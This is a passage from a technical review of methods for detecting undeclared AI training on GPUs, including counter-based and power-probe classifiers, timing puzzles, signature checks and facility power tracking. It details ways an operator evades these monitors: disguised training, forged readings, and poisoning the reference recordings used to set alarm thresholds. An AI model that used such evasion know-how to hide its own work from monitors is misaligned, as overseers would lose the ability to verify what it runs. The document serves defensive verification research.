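| 1 | Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use or imitating other programs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining several methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
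| 4, several GPUs | Disguising training that runs on several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with full knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Training on some disguises helps the classifier detect others. For families of disguise it had not seen, its average detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2% when the two from round five are included. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise 100% of the time in every round.

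These averages give each family equal weight, but an operator would look for the disguise that works best. Five of the twenty families had detection rates below 90%. The hardest to detect, at 42.6%, mixed a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters. To design it, the operator needed to know the classifier's inner workings. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. But another family, which kept the chip's utilisation low, required no such knowledge and had a detection rate of only 59.1%.

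The results for several GPUs are more encouraging for a verifier, because large training runs need many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute these results to the traffic between GPUs, which anyone disguising training would also have to account for. The nine counters don't measure the direct links that carry most of this traffic, so the classifier presumably detects it through its effects on power and utilisation. Each test ran on a single server with up to eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive, but they haven't tested this.

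They also rely on the extra energy that the backward pass uses for each token. A verifier can apply this directly only if it knows how many tokens the chip processed, because a chip that trains for an hour can use as much energy as one that reads prompts for an hour.

### Chips the classifier has not seen

A verifier will regularly meet new hardware that its classifiers weren't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained classifiers on one GPU model and tested them on another. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both were data-centre GPUs, but often fell below 50%, which is no better than guessing, when the classifiers were trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-centre GPU.

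They then fitted the classifier to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and above 99% for the B200. This is a strong result for undisguised work, and it suggests that a verifier could use one classifier at many sites. But the test was easier than real use would be, because several of the GPUs closely resemble another in the set (there are two versions each of the A100 and the H100) and the classifier had probably seen many of the same programs on other GPUs. The test therefore mostly covers familiar work on new hardware, and only on NVIDIA GPUs. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's chips have different counters, and no one knows how well the method would work on them.

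The recordings also don't include an inference server with many simultaneous users, which is how AI companies usually serve their models, so the false-alarm rate for such servers could be quite different.

### Forged counter readings

All these figures assume that the readings are genuine. This is fairly realistic if the monitored party rents its chips, because the cloud provider controls the machine and can read the counters itself. The customer can change what the chip does but can't falsify the readings.

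An operator that owns the chips is in a much stronger position because it can forge or replay power readings. A reading passes from a sensor on the GPU through the GPU's firmware and driver, then reaches the monitoring program through the NVML library, and the operator controls the software along this path.

Rahman and Tajdari name three protections a real system would need. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path the operator can't alter, for example inside protected firmware. The chip must sign each reading with a key stored in hardware and include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator can't reuse old readings. The machine must also check at start-up that the monitoring program hasn't been replaced, since the operator could otherwise install one that labels everything as inference.

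An independent meter can provide a partial check even without new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari compared the reported power of a desktop GPU with readings from a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads the relationship was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 W,

with a typical error of 38 W. If the counters reported 150 W while the plug measured 400 W, the verifier would have expected about 222 W and would have good reason to investigate. The plug also exposed some disguises in which the counters were honest. Four families kept the computer's main processor so busy that the power draw outside the GPU rose to 180–230 W, compared with 68–80 W for ordinary AI and scientific work. The counters on the GPU can't detect this.

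### Timing and memory challenges

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) doubt that protected counters will be available soon. They point out that the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its use, and that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments in Intel and AMD processors. They propose a method that doesn't require trusting the chip's readings or the computer it sits in. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes, because a chip that is secretly busy with something else will be slower.

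They tried three kinds of computing puzzle. In one, the chip searches for an input whose hash falls below a target value. If it makes R attempts per second and each succeeds with probability p, the average solving time is

E[T] = 1/(Rp).

A hidden job that takes up half the chip's capacity halves R and doubles the average solving time. But a chip can solve a single puzzle almost immediately by luck, and solving times typically vary by as much as their average. Averaging over n puzzles reduces this variation to 1/√n of the average, or about 22% for the 20 puzzles that Monfared and colleagues recommend as a minimum. A second type of puzzle requires a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result. Its solving time is much more predictable, so fewer puzzles are needed. A third type uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same circuits as AI work.

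In the memory challenge, the verifier fills most of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart, asks for a hash that depends on scattered pieces of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 GB of data on an H100, fetching it added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. Running a language model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the data out of memory and produced a visible delay.

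In tests on an H100 and an older T4, larger models generally slowed the puzzles more. Monfared and colleagues tested only inference as the competing workload, and they did not calculate detection or false-alarm rates. A delay shows that the chip is busy but not what it is running, so the method can't replace a classifier where inference is allowed and training is not. It is better suited to chips that the operator has declared idle or that are supposed to do only a small amount of work.

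The challenges also burden honest operators. Continuous puzzles use power and slow down legitimate work. The memory challenge barely affects speed, but it reserves 60 GB that the operator can't use. Monfared and colleagues accept that another GPU of the same model could answer in the monitored chip's place. A verifier worried about undeclared chips might not accept this.

### A probe on the power cable

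Gargiulo and Kulp also avoid relying on the operator's software, in their case by using a sensor. Their corpus contains 930 ordinary five-second recordings from one H200. They ran seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with several batches per weight update. They recorded each combination ten times, reloading the model each time. For each model, they generally kept the batch size the same in training and inference so that the classifier couldn't simply learn to recognise large batches.

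The remaining 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, mostly single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting, copying memory or calculating Fourier transforms. They are useful for comparison but much simpler than a complete scientific program, such as a climate model.

The classifier is again a two-stage random forest, with 30 features. Twenty-two describe how the signal's energy is spread over different frequencies, and eight describe its pattern over time, such as how often it falls quiet. None depends on the absolute strength of the signal. The classifier was 97% accurate on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training". The F1 score, averaged over the three classes, was 0.955. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate from 10 million to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy was still 95%.

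They then added 680 recordings of disguised training, covering four types of disguise on all seventeen models. They tested three versions of the classifier. The first was trained only on ordinary work, the second's training data included the three disguises it wasn't being tested on, and the third's included the tested disguise but on different models. They also measured how much the disguises slowed training on four of the models.

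| Work on the chip | Classifier knew only ordinary work | Classifier knew the other disguises | Classifier knew this disguise on other models | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | None |
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
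| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and their width for LoRA shows that the results differ considerably between models. A new disguise is evidently harder for the classifier to handle than a new model. No version of the classifier was tested on both at once, which a verifier would have to expect in practice.

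LoRA mixed with inference is hard to detect because the weight update takes up only about 1% of the recording. The features describe the whole five seconds, so such a brief event hardly changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule to detect the update itself. If the forest classifies a recording as inference but the recording contains a short, deep dip with mostly low frequencies, the rule changes the label to training. They set the required depth just high enough that the rule did not relabel any ordinary inference or non-AI recording.

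This simple rule raised detection to at least 98%. But the researchers designed it after seeing how this disguise works, so the figure is weak evidence that the rule would catch a different one. The rule also added some false alarms when they set the depth on one part of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Every training recording in the corpus contains at least one complete update, but a large model may take longer than five seconds between updates, so a verifier should record continuously rather than take occasional short samples.

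Kimpson applied the published classifiers to other recordings from an H200. The version trained on examples of disguised training detected all three test runs that contained hidden training, but it also labelled every window of permitted prefill, in which the chip only processes prompts, as training. The chip was the same type as in the original study, so the false alarms probably came from the difference in workload. This suggests that the seventeen models in the corpus, all run under very similar conditions, were not varied enough for the 97% accuracy on unseen models to carry over to other workloads.

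Kimpson also fitted a classifier to examples from the new set-up. It performed far better, nearly as well as a test that learns only from permitted work, but its threshold was fragile. Almost all permitted windows scored exactly zero, so the threshold was also zero, and a single vote for training among 500 trees was enough to flag AI work. A small change in the permitted work could therefore produce many false alarms.

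### Counters or probe

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their faster sensor makes disguises substantially harder. Their worst case with the probe was 48–88%, and Rahman and Tajdari's with counters was 42.6%, but part of this difference may come from testing against a weaker opponent. Rahman and Tajdari designed their hardest disguise with full knowledge of the classifier, an advantage that Gargiulo and Kulp did not give their operator.

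The headline figures can't be compared directly either. The 98.2% in the counter study is for two-class classification and includes disguised training. The 97% in the probe study is for three classes, without disguises, on models the classifier had not seen. Gargiulo and Kulp cite the 98.2% as the average for unseen disguises, but that average is 92.2%, or 95.2% without the disguises from round five. They also present their five-second recordings as an advantage over windows of 15 to 60 seconds, although the counter-based classifier was almost as accurate overall with five-second windows.

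| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine counters, one reading per second | Current in the supply cable, 10 million readings per second |
| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 |
| Inference in the examples | Image, speech and language models, including text generation | Prompt reading only |
| Disguises | Twenty families, two of them designed with knowledge of the classifier | Four types |
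| Operator's loss of speed | Not reported | 28–69% |
| What the verifier must secure | The chip's readings | The probe and its connection to the chip |

The counter study has far broader evidence than the probe study, and only the counter study has results on new hardware. But an operator can't forge the probe's readings in software, and the probe can detect a weight update lasting a fraction of a second. The added rule depends on detecting these updates, which counters read once per second would blur. A verifier with enough access could use both methods, and a mismatch between them would be suspicious.

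### The price of fooling a classifier

In 2024, before either study, Scher and Thiergart expected that an operator could defeat this kind of classification by training about 20% more slowly.

The disguises that researchers have measured so far have an overhead of more than 20%. A 28% loss of throughput makes the same training take 1.4 times as long, and a 69% loss makes it take 3.3 times as long. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, even the classifier trained only on ordinary work detected the disguise with the lowest overhead, breaking up the optimizer update, every time. Slowing the chip, which is closest to the 2024 example, reduced throughput by about 40% and was still detected 74–92% of the time. The detection rate was 100% after the classifier had been trained on other disguises. The specific prediction that training could easily escape detection with 20% overhead therefore looks too pessimistic.

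Mixing LoRA with inference better supports Scher and Thiergart's argument. It slowed training by as little as 34% on one model, and without the added rule the classifier missed a large share of the recordings. The true slowdown is larger, because Gargiulo and Kulp measured it against full fine-tuning, and LoRA is normally much faster. An operator might use LoRA to adapt an existing model, but because it changes so few parameters, it is a poor substitute for the large training runs that most proposed agreements would restrict.

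An operator also has to stay hidden for the whole run, so more recordings give a classifier more chances to catch it. If a classifier catches 48% of five-second recordings, and the results were independent, the operator would have about a 0.14% chance (0.52¹⁰) of escaping ten in a row. The real chance is higher, because a disguise that works on a particular model in one window will probably work in the next, and the operator can rehearse on its own chips until it finds a suitable combination. More recordings also produce more false alarms.

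Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the verifier has the advantage, which is fair for the disguises they tried. But the research so far has been small compared with what a state could do. Their experiments took 117 GPU-hours and used PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. They did not test an operator who writes custom low-level code for the chip, and they leave open whether someone who knows the classifier can always defeat it and how much doing so would slow the computation.

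The verifier can refit its classifier after each disguise it discovers, but it may never discover the ones that fool the classifier. It also has to avoid accusing honest operators, which is hard when their workloads differ from the labelled examples, as the false alarms on permitted prefill show. The temporary code access that Scher and Thiergart proposed would let the verifier take its examples from the operator's own approved workloads.

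## Comparing measurements with recordings of permitted work

The verifier records the operator's chips while they do permitted work, fits a model to those recordings, and flags any later readings that look different. This requires no examples of prohibited work. In Kimpson's test, the method needed good recordings to succeed, and some faults in the recordings made it fail without any visible sign.

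### Scher and Thiergart's procedure

Inspectors see the code for a short time at the start, and again only if something changes:

1. The operator runs its most common approved workloads on its own chips. One of Scher and Thiergart's examples is inference with Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, on a cluster of 128 H100s.
2. An inspector with temporary access to the code confirms that the chips are really running these workloads.
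3. At the same time, the inspector records high-level measures such as power draw and network traffic.
4. The verifier fits a model to the recordings.
5. The inspector gives up access to the code, and the verifier monitors only the high-level measures.
6. If the readings depart clearly from the approved signatures, or the operator introduces a new type of workload, inspectors review the code again. They then decide whether the operator has broken the agreement or the model needs updating.

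This is practical only if the operator has a manageable number of workloads. Scher and Thiergart expect it will, because they think a large share of AI chips will run inference on a few popular models.

The procedure reveals less than permanent code access would. A model probably draws power in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. The operator could therefore run harmless requests while the inspector watches and keep later, sensitive requests private.

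The inspectors would still see valuable secrets during the recording. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, or requiring inspectors to live on site for a while and have little contact with their home country. If AI is advancing quickly, what the inspectors learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

### Why a signature should be hard to imitate

A verifier that builds a general classifier has to fit it to measurements from chips it can access. The classifier may not work on the operator's chips, because the operator may use different model designs, different software or even chips of its own design. The operator can also run any code it likes, and small changes may be enough to fool the classifier. Scher and Thiergart imagine that training uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and inference uses 20%. An operator that slowed its training to match inference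 would need twice as much time or twice as many chips, which a determined state might accept.

Recording the operator's own chips avoids the mismatch in hardware and software. It also makes hidden training harder to disguise, because the training has to look like a particular approved workload on particular chips, whereas to fool a general classifier it only has to look unlike training. Scher and Thiergart thought a signature check could plausibly work even against competent adversaries. However, each extra workload approved in the declaration gives the operator another pattern to imitate.

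They rated the method's feasibility as high, with less than two years of development. The sensors need no substantially new technology, although producing enough of them could take months or years. Their optimism rested partly on the studies of supercomputers, where nobody was trying to hide anything, and they left several questions open:

- Which measures should the verifier record?
- How finely must it define a workload? The same model might need separate signatures on 16 and on 128 H100s.
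- Are the readings of each workload specific enough to tell it apart from other work?
- How stable are signatures over time?
- How much access do inspectors need to be confident that the code they see is the code the chips run?
- How often may inspectors investigate an alarm, and how much may they see when they do?

### Signatures recorded on other hardware

Baker and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't require recording the operator's chips doing approved work. The verifier first confirms a declared workload by other means, such as re-execution, then runs it on similar chips in a trusted cluster and records the signature there. Alternatively, the operator may be able to derive the signature by modelling how the workload would run on its hardware. The verifier accepts an hour of chip time as explained only if the readings match the expected signature of a confirmed workload.

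If the verifier makes the recording on its own chips, the operator can't secretly train on them at the same time. But the signature then has to carry over to the operator's chips, which brings back some of the mismatch that Scher and Thiergart wanted to avoid. Baker and colleagues also warn that someone could have built a backdoor, or hidden flaw, into the hardware used for the recording. If the operator does the modelling, the verifier needs a way to check the model.

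An operator might also compress a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. The readings would look right, but the chips would have time left for other work. Baker and colleagues do not know whether this is possible and recommend testing it. If it is, the verifier would need additional measurements or restrictions on how the operator runs its workloads.

### Kimpson's recordings

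Kimpson tested the original version, in which the recordings come from the monitored chip. The chip was an H200 with a current probe clamped around its supply cable, and the equipment took about 200,000 readings per second. The 62 runs produced 23.4 hours of recordings. All the AI runs used a language model with eight layers and 168 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, non-AI work, and training disguised in five ways. Time-sharing alternates training with permitted inference, and co-location runs both at once on the same chip. The other three alter the timing or power of the training itself. The co-located training received roughly a quarter, a half or three quarters of the chip's time, so it would take at least 1.3 to 4 times as long as on a chip of its own.

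The recordings span several days. Kimpson developed the method on the earlier days, kept one whole day for testing, and used the next day to set the alarm threshold. Each five-second window yields 25 features, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

### How an isolation forest scores a window

The model is an isolation forest, which measures how easily random cuts separate a window from the others. Kimpson fitted it to 680 windows of declared work: 340 of decode, 170 of prefill and 170 of idling.

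To build a tree, the program picks one of the 25 features at random and cuts the windows into two groups at a random value of that feature. It keeps cutting each group in the same way. Isolating an unusual window takes far fewer cuts than isolating one that resembles many others. For example, suppose most windows have values between 0.4 and 0.6 on some feature and one has a value of 0.95. The first cut on that feature has about a 64% chance of falling between 0.6 and 0.95, which would isolate the unusual window.

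The forest consists of 500 such trees. A new window x receives the score

s(x) = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts it takes to isolate x, and c is the number that a random tree would need on average. With the software's default of 256 windows per tree, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 cuts has a score of 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the window becomes easier to isolate. Unlike a random forest, an isolation forest needs no labels.

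### From a score to an alarm

Scher and Thiergart said only that later readings should be "sufficiently close to the baseline", so Kimpson had to choose a threshold. It came from separate recordings, with 170 windows of decode and 170 of idling. The threshold τ is the score that 95% of these windows stay below:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores, with α = 0.05.

The threshold is 0.629, which corresponds to about 6.9 cuts. About 17 of the 340 permitted windows score above it. The reference consists of the recordings used for the fit and those used to set the threshold.

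The monitor examines a new five-second window every second. An alarm begins when three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold, and it ends after five consecutive windows score below it.

### Results with a complete reference

The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9% of windows for each other disguise. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows on the test day.

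That day also included 192 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes and alternated with permitted inference. The recordings cut off four episodes, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, close to the minimum for a rule that requires three flagged windows a second apart. For 47 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, presumably left over from the previous episode. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor flagged few windows between episodes.

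The exact settings made little difference. The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson varied α from 1% to 10%, or varied the number of flagged windows needed for an alarm from two out of three to five out of five.

There was one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent only 0.475 hours, or about 29 minutes, on decode. No alarms in such a short time is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If alarms occur independently, the 95% upper bound is

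3.0 / 0.475 h ≈ 6.3 alarms per hour,

or about 150 a day for one busy chip. The true rate could be far lower, but nobody has measured it. The test day included no prefill, so its false-alarm rate on new recordings is also unknown.

The co-location result is less certain than that for the 188 episodes because all three co-located runs come from the recordings Kimpson used to develop the method, and none took place on the test day.

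A classifier fitted to labelled examples from the same chip did nearly as well, but it caught only 76% of the windows in one run with irregular timing. This is some support, though not strong support, for Scher and Thiergart's claim that signatures are harder to evade, because nobody designed a disguise specifically to defeat the signature check.

### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson then damaged the reference on purpose to see how the check would fail. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier can't distinguish the operator from one that is following the rules.

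| Reference | Co-located training flagged | Hidden episodes on the test day | Permitted work missing from the fit | Alarms begun on permitted decode / idling | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit: decode, prefill, idling. Threshold: decode, idling | 100% | All 188 caught | None | 0 / 1 | None |
| Prefill left out of the fit and the threshold recordings | Not reported | Not reported | 100% of prefill flagged | Not reported | Loud |
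| Fit: decode. Threshold: decode | 100% | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of 188 | 100% of prefill and idling flagged | 2 / 4 | Loud |
| Fit: decode. Threshold: decode, idling | 0% | All 188 missed | 0% of prefill flagged | 0 / 0 | Silent |

When both parts of the reference contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Only four alarms began during idling, probably because each one lasted for almost an entire recording. A verifier should therefore check how long alarms last as well as how many there are, and would then know that a monitor like this is useless.

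Adding idling only to the threshold recordings replaced the obvious failure with one the verifier would not notice. An idle chip looks very different from one doing decode, so its windows had high scores under the decode-only fit. Half of the threshold recordings were idle, so the top 5% of scores all came from idling. This raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, well above the scores of hidden training. Prefill was also missing from the fit, but its scores were below the new threshold too, so the verifier would not have noticed that it was missing.

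This can happen without cheating. Inspectors could easily record a workload on the day they set the threshold and forget that the fit didn't include it.

### Why a little training in the reference is enough

A dishonest operator could also train during the recording. This is particularly effective while the verifier is setting the threshold, because the threshold depends only on the highest few percent of scores. Suppose there are n windows of honest work and k windows of training, and the training windows all have higher scores. The threshold ends up among the scores of training once training makes up a share α of the total:

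k / (n + k) ≥ α, which means k ≥ αn / (1 − α).

With 340 honest windows and α = 5%, this gives k ≥ 17.9. Kimpson found that 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recording, were enough to reduce detection of one co-located run to zero.

Aiming for fewer false alarms makes the problem worse. Four windows are enough to corrupt the monitor when α is 1%, compared with 38 when it is 10%. The higher threshold also reduces alarms on permitted work, so a corrupted monitor looks slightly better than an uncorrupted one.

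When the fit includes windows of training, the forest treats similar training as normal. With 50 such windows, or 7% of the fit, the check flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run but still flagged all of a run that used LoRA. Hiding the co-located run took more training windows. Its median detection rate was 35% after Kimpson added 500 and reached zero at 1,000, or 60% of the fit.

Corrupting the data used for the fit therefore mainly hides training that resembles the added examples, and hiding other kinds of training can require far more added examples. An attacker needs to corrupt very few of the recordings used to set the threshold to hide the prohibited work that looks most like permitted work.

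### Witnessed recordings and positive controls

The verifier could witness the recordings and make sure that the operator cannot train during them. Scher and Thiergart's temporary code access serves this purpose. But inspectors would need to be confident that no other code ran on the chip during the recording, even for a minute or two. Kimpson's reference came from the researcher's own honest runs, so the experiment doesn't show how a verifier could gain that confidence. Kimpson notes a similar difficulty in nuclear warhead inspection, where the hard part is showing that the reference warhead is authentic.

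A verifier can detect some failures afterwards with a positive control, which means deliberately running some training to see whether the monitor flags it. With the complete reference, the monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training. The monitor that failed silently because its reference lacked idle recordings flagged only 0.17%, so one short test would have exposed the failure.

The same test would not reveal the problem if the recordings used to set a monitor's threshold included those 18 windows of training. That monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training but missed the co-located run entirely. Ordinary training looks less like permitted work than the co-located training does, so the monitor still detects it with a somewhat higher threshold. A useful control has to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden work the verifier is worried about does.

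One of the main advantages of the signature check is that the verifier can build the monitor without examples of disguised training. This advantage is weaker than it appears because the verifier still needs such examples to test whether the monitor works, and it can only test for disguises it can think of.

The verifier should also test the monitor on new recordings of every declared workload. An alarm would show that the reference is missing something. The absence of an alarm is less informative, because raising the threshold can suppress alarms, as happened with prefill. The verifier should therefore use positive controls alongside these tests, and neither replaces witnessed recordings.

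### Stability over time

The full reference worked well for decode across the five days of the experiment. Kimpson recorded five decode runs in four sessions, each on a different day, and the check wrongly flagged only 5 of their 850 windows (0.6%). Each flagged window was the first of its run, so the errors seem to come from starting the workload rather than from gradual change. Three of the runs were part of the reference, which would tend to lower the overall error rate, but the rate for the two test-day runs was also 0.6%.

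A reference from a single session was much less reliable. In a rougher test, Kimpson fitted a reference to ten windows spread over about four minutes of one decode run. The reference flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode on other days. These small references used a different threshold rule, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.6%. Still, they suggest that a verifier should record each workload in several sessions, so inspectors would need access more than once.

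Idling was less stable than decode. The check flagged 9% of idle windows in the threshold recordings but only 0.1% on the test day, one day earlier. The measuring equipment may be partly responsible, because it had no filter to remove signals too fast for it to sample properly, and such signals show up as false, slower ones. The effect was negligible during training, but on an idle chip the false signals could be up to 13 times as strong as the real ones.

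This matters because the idle windows largely determined the threshold. A different digitiser or a filter could change it, and Kimpson did not test either. Five days is also short compared with an agreement that might last years, during which operators would update software and chips would age.

### How finely to define a workload

Decode and prefill need separate recordings, even for the same model, because they load the chip very differently. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the check flagged all the prefill work. The verifier didn't need a separate detector for each phase, however. A single forest fitted to decode, prefill and idling accepted all but one of 170 prefill windows, although those windows were also used to fit it.

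A real operator would have many more workloads to declare. It might serve dozens of models to a changing number of users, with prompts and answers of different lengths. Kimpson didn't test how much larger the reference gets, or how much more work it takes to record, as an operator declares more workloads.

A large reference can be organised by program segment. In *ShadowScope*, a computer security paper, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) do this to detect outside attackers who tamper with GPU programs. They argue that one recording of a whole program is too fragile, because noise, scheduling and different inputs can shift or stretch the readings, so they check each segment separately against trusted recordings. The program sends short markers showing where each segment begins and which settings it uses, so that the monitor can select the right recording.

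In controlled tests on two NVIDIA GPUs, Almusaddar and colleagues' *ShadowScope* detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate as low as zero. A verifier could similarly keep separate recordings for different models, phases and levels of demand. But *ShadowScope* relies on trustworthy on-chip counters and an honest program owner, and in AI verification the owner is the party under suspicion. A dishonest operator could send the marker for whichever permitted segment its hidden work most resembles.

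### A thin margin between permitted and hidden work

With the complete reference, scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.68 for declared windows and from 0.66 to 0.71 for ordinary training, co-located training and non-AI work. The ranges overlap only because of the first window of each decode run.

The check flagged every window of the hardest co-located run, but by a small margin. The lowest score was 0.658, compared with the threshold of 0.629. The isolation forest needed about 6.2 random cuts on average to isolate that window, and the check would have missed it at 6.9. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on one recording of decode and one of idling. When Kimpson resampled these recordings, the threshold varied between 0.545 and 0.641. The lowest-scoring window would still have exceeded the highest of these values, but only by 0.017.

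An operator that could measure its own chips and adjust its training might close such a small gap. It would first have to learn roughly where the threshold was, and the adjustments might slow the training. Nobody has yet tried this, so the chance of success and the size of any slowdown are unknown.

### Undeclared work that is not training

The signature check was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip did undeclared non-AI work, while the trained classifier raised no alarm on the same recordings. Both worked as intended, because the check detects undeclared work and the classifier detects training. The check's score can't distinguish ordinary training from non-AI work, since both produce almost the same range of scores.

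The check can raise an alarm even when a model has learned nothing. In one of Kimpson's runs, the program carried out training but discarded every weight update, and the check still flagged every window.

Whether this is a weakness depends on the agreement. If the operator must declare all its work, these alarms are justified. If the agreement prohibits only large training runs, many alarms may come from harmless jobs that the operator forgot to declare or didn't think it had to. A verifier could also run a trained classifier to estimate which alarms involve training, but the classifier would make some errors too.

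### Conditions nobody has tested

Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector, but a well-funded state's probably would. The recordings included LoRA on its own and full fine-tuning mixed with inference, and the check caught both. They did not include LoRA mixed with a large amount of inference, which produces a much weaker signal than either. This was the hardest disguise to detect for Rahman and Tajdari and for Gargiulo and Kulp's original classifier, so it is the most obvious one to test next.

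The probe also missed some of the chip's power draw. It measured only the separate supply cable, but an H200 of this type also draws current through the slot that connects it to the computer. Kimpson measured only power, although Scher and Thiergart had suggested combining it with other measurements, such as network traffic. Additional measurements would probably make imitation harder, since the hidden work would have to match all of them at once.

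The largest gap is in scale. Scher and Thiergart envisioned signatures of whole clusters, such as a model running on 128 chips, but Kimpson monitored one chip and did not test whether a single probe could cover several.

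## Measurements of a whole cluster: facility power and network traffic

A large data centre has tens of thousands of chips, and an operator is unlikely to let a verifier attach a probe to each one. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore assume that the verifier has a single power meter on the input of a rack or the whole facility. The verifier can add such a meter to an existing building and protect it against tampering.

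This kind of meter takes perhaps ten readings per second, about a millionth as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. That is too slow to show the brief optimizer update, and each reading is the total power of all the jobs behind the meter. The verifier can still see the power pattern shared by the chips in a synchronised training job, which repeats about once a second.

### A simulated data centre

Operators treat facility-scale power recordings as proprietary, so the three researchers tested their detector on simulated ones. They took the training part of the simulation from a 2025 study of power-grid stability, which had based it on published measurements. Training step i lasts

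T_i = 1 / (f₀ g_i (1 + ξ_i)).

Here f₀ is the job's basic rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second. The term ξ_i is a random variation of about 10%, drawn separately for each step. The term g_i drifts slowly around 1 to model the effect of a single overheating chip or congested link, which can slow the whole job by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. In each step, power falls by about 30% while the chips communicate.

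One large training run accounts for 90% of the simulated facility's peak AI power. Four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison case, inference replaces only the large run, so the verifier has to detect a large run while other training is always running. The researchers also deliberately made the simulated inference power fluctuate more than training power in the frequency range they search.

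### Following a rhythm that drifts

Looking for a tall peak in the frequency spectrum of a five-minute recording works only if the job's steps repeat at a steady rate. If the job slows from 1.1 to 0.9 steps per second during the recording, the signal's energy spreads over many neighbouring frequencies and no single peak stands out.

The detector instead cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculates a separate spectrum for each frame. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The detector searches 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart. For frequency k in frame j, it compares the energy S_kj with the median energy of that frame:

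L_kj = ln(S_kj / median_j)

A value of 3 means that this frequency has about 20 times the typical energy. The detector then looks for a path through the grid that stays on high values without jumping around. The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ],

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the path's frequency in frame j, and λ = 1 is the penalty for moving by one frequency between frames. A small invented example with three frequencies and four frames shows how the penalty works.

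| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 Hz | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.00 Hz | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.06 Hz | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

A path that stays at 0.94 Hz has values that sum to 3.0 + 2.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 6.0, so its score is 6.0/4 = 1.5. A path that stays there for two frames, then moves to 1.00 Hz and on to 1.06 Hz, has values that sum to 3.0 + 2.5 + 2.8 + 2.6 = 10.9. Subtracting a penalty of 2 for its two moves leaves 8.9, for a score of about 2.2, and no other path scores higher. With inference, the high values are scattered at random, and the penalty for jumping ten frequencies to reach the next one is larger than the value gained.

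A real five-minute grid contains 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one in fewer than 20,000 comparisons by keeping only the best path to each frequency in each frame. Engineers have used the same method to track submarines by sound, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves whose frequency wanders.

The verifier raises an alarm if V exceeds a threshold that only 1% of simulated inference recordings reach, here about 0.91.

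### Detection when the operator does not hide

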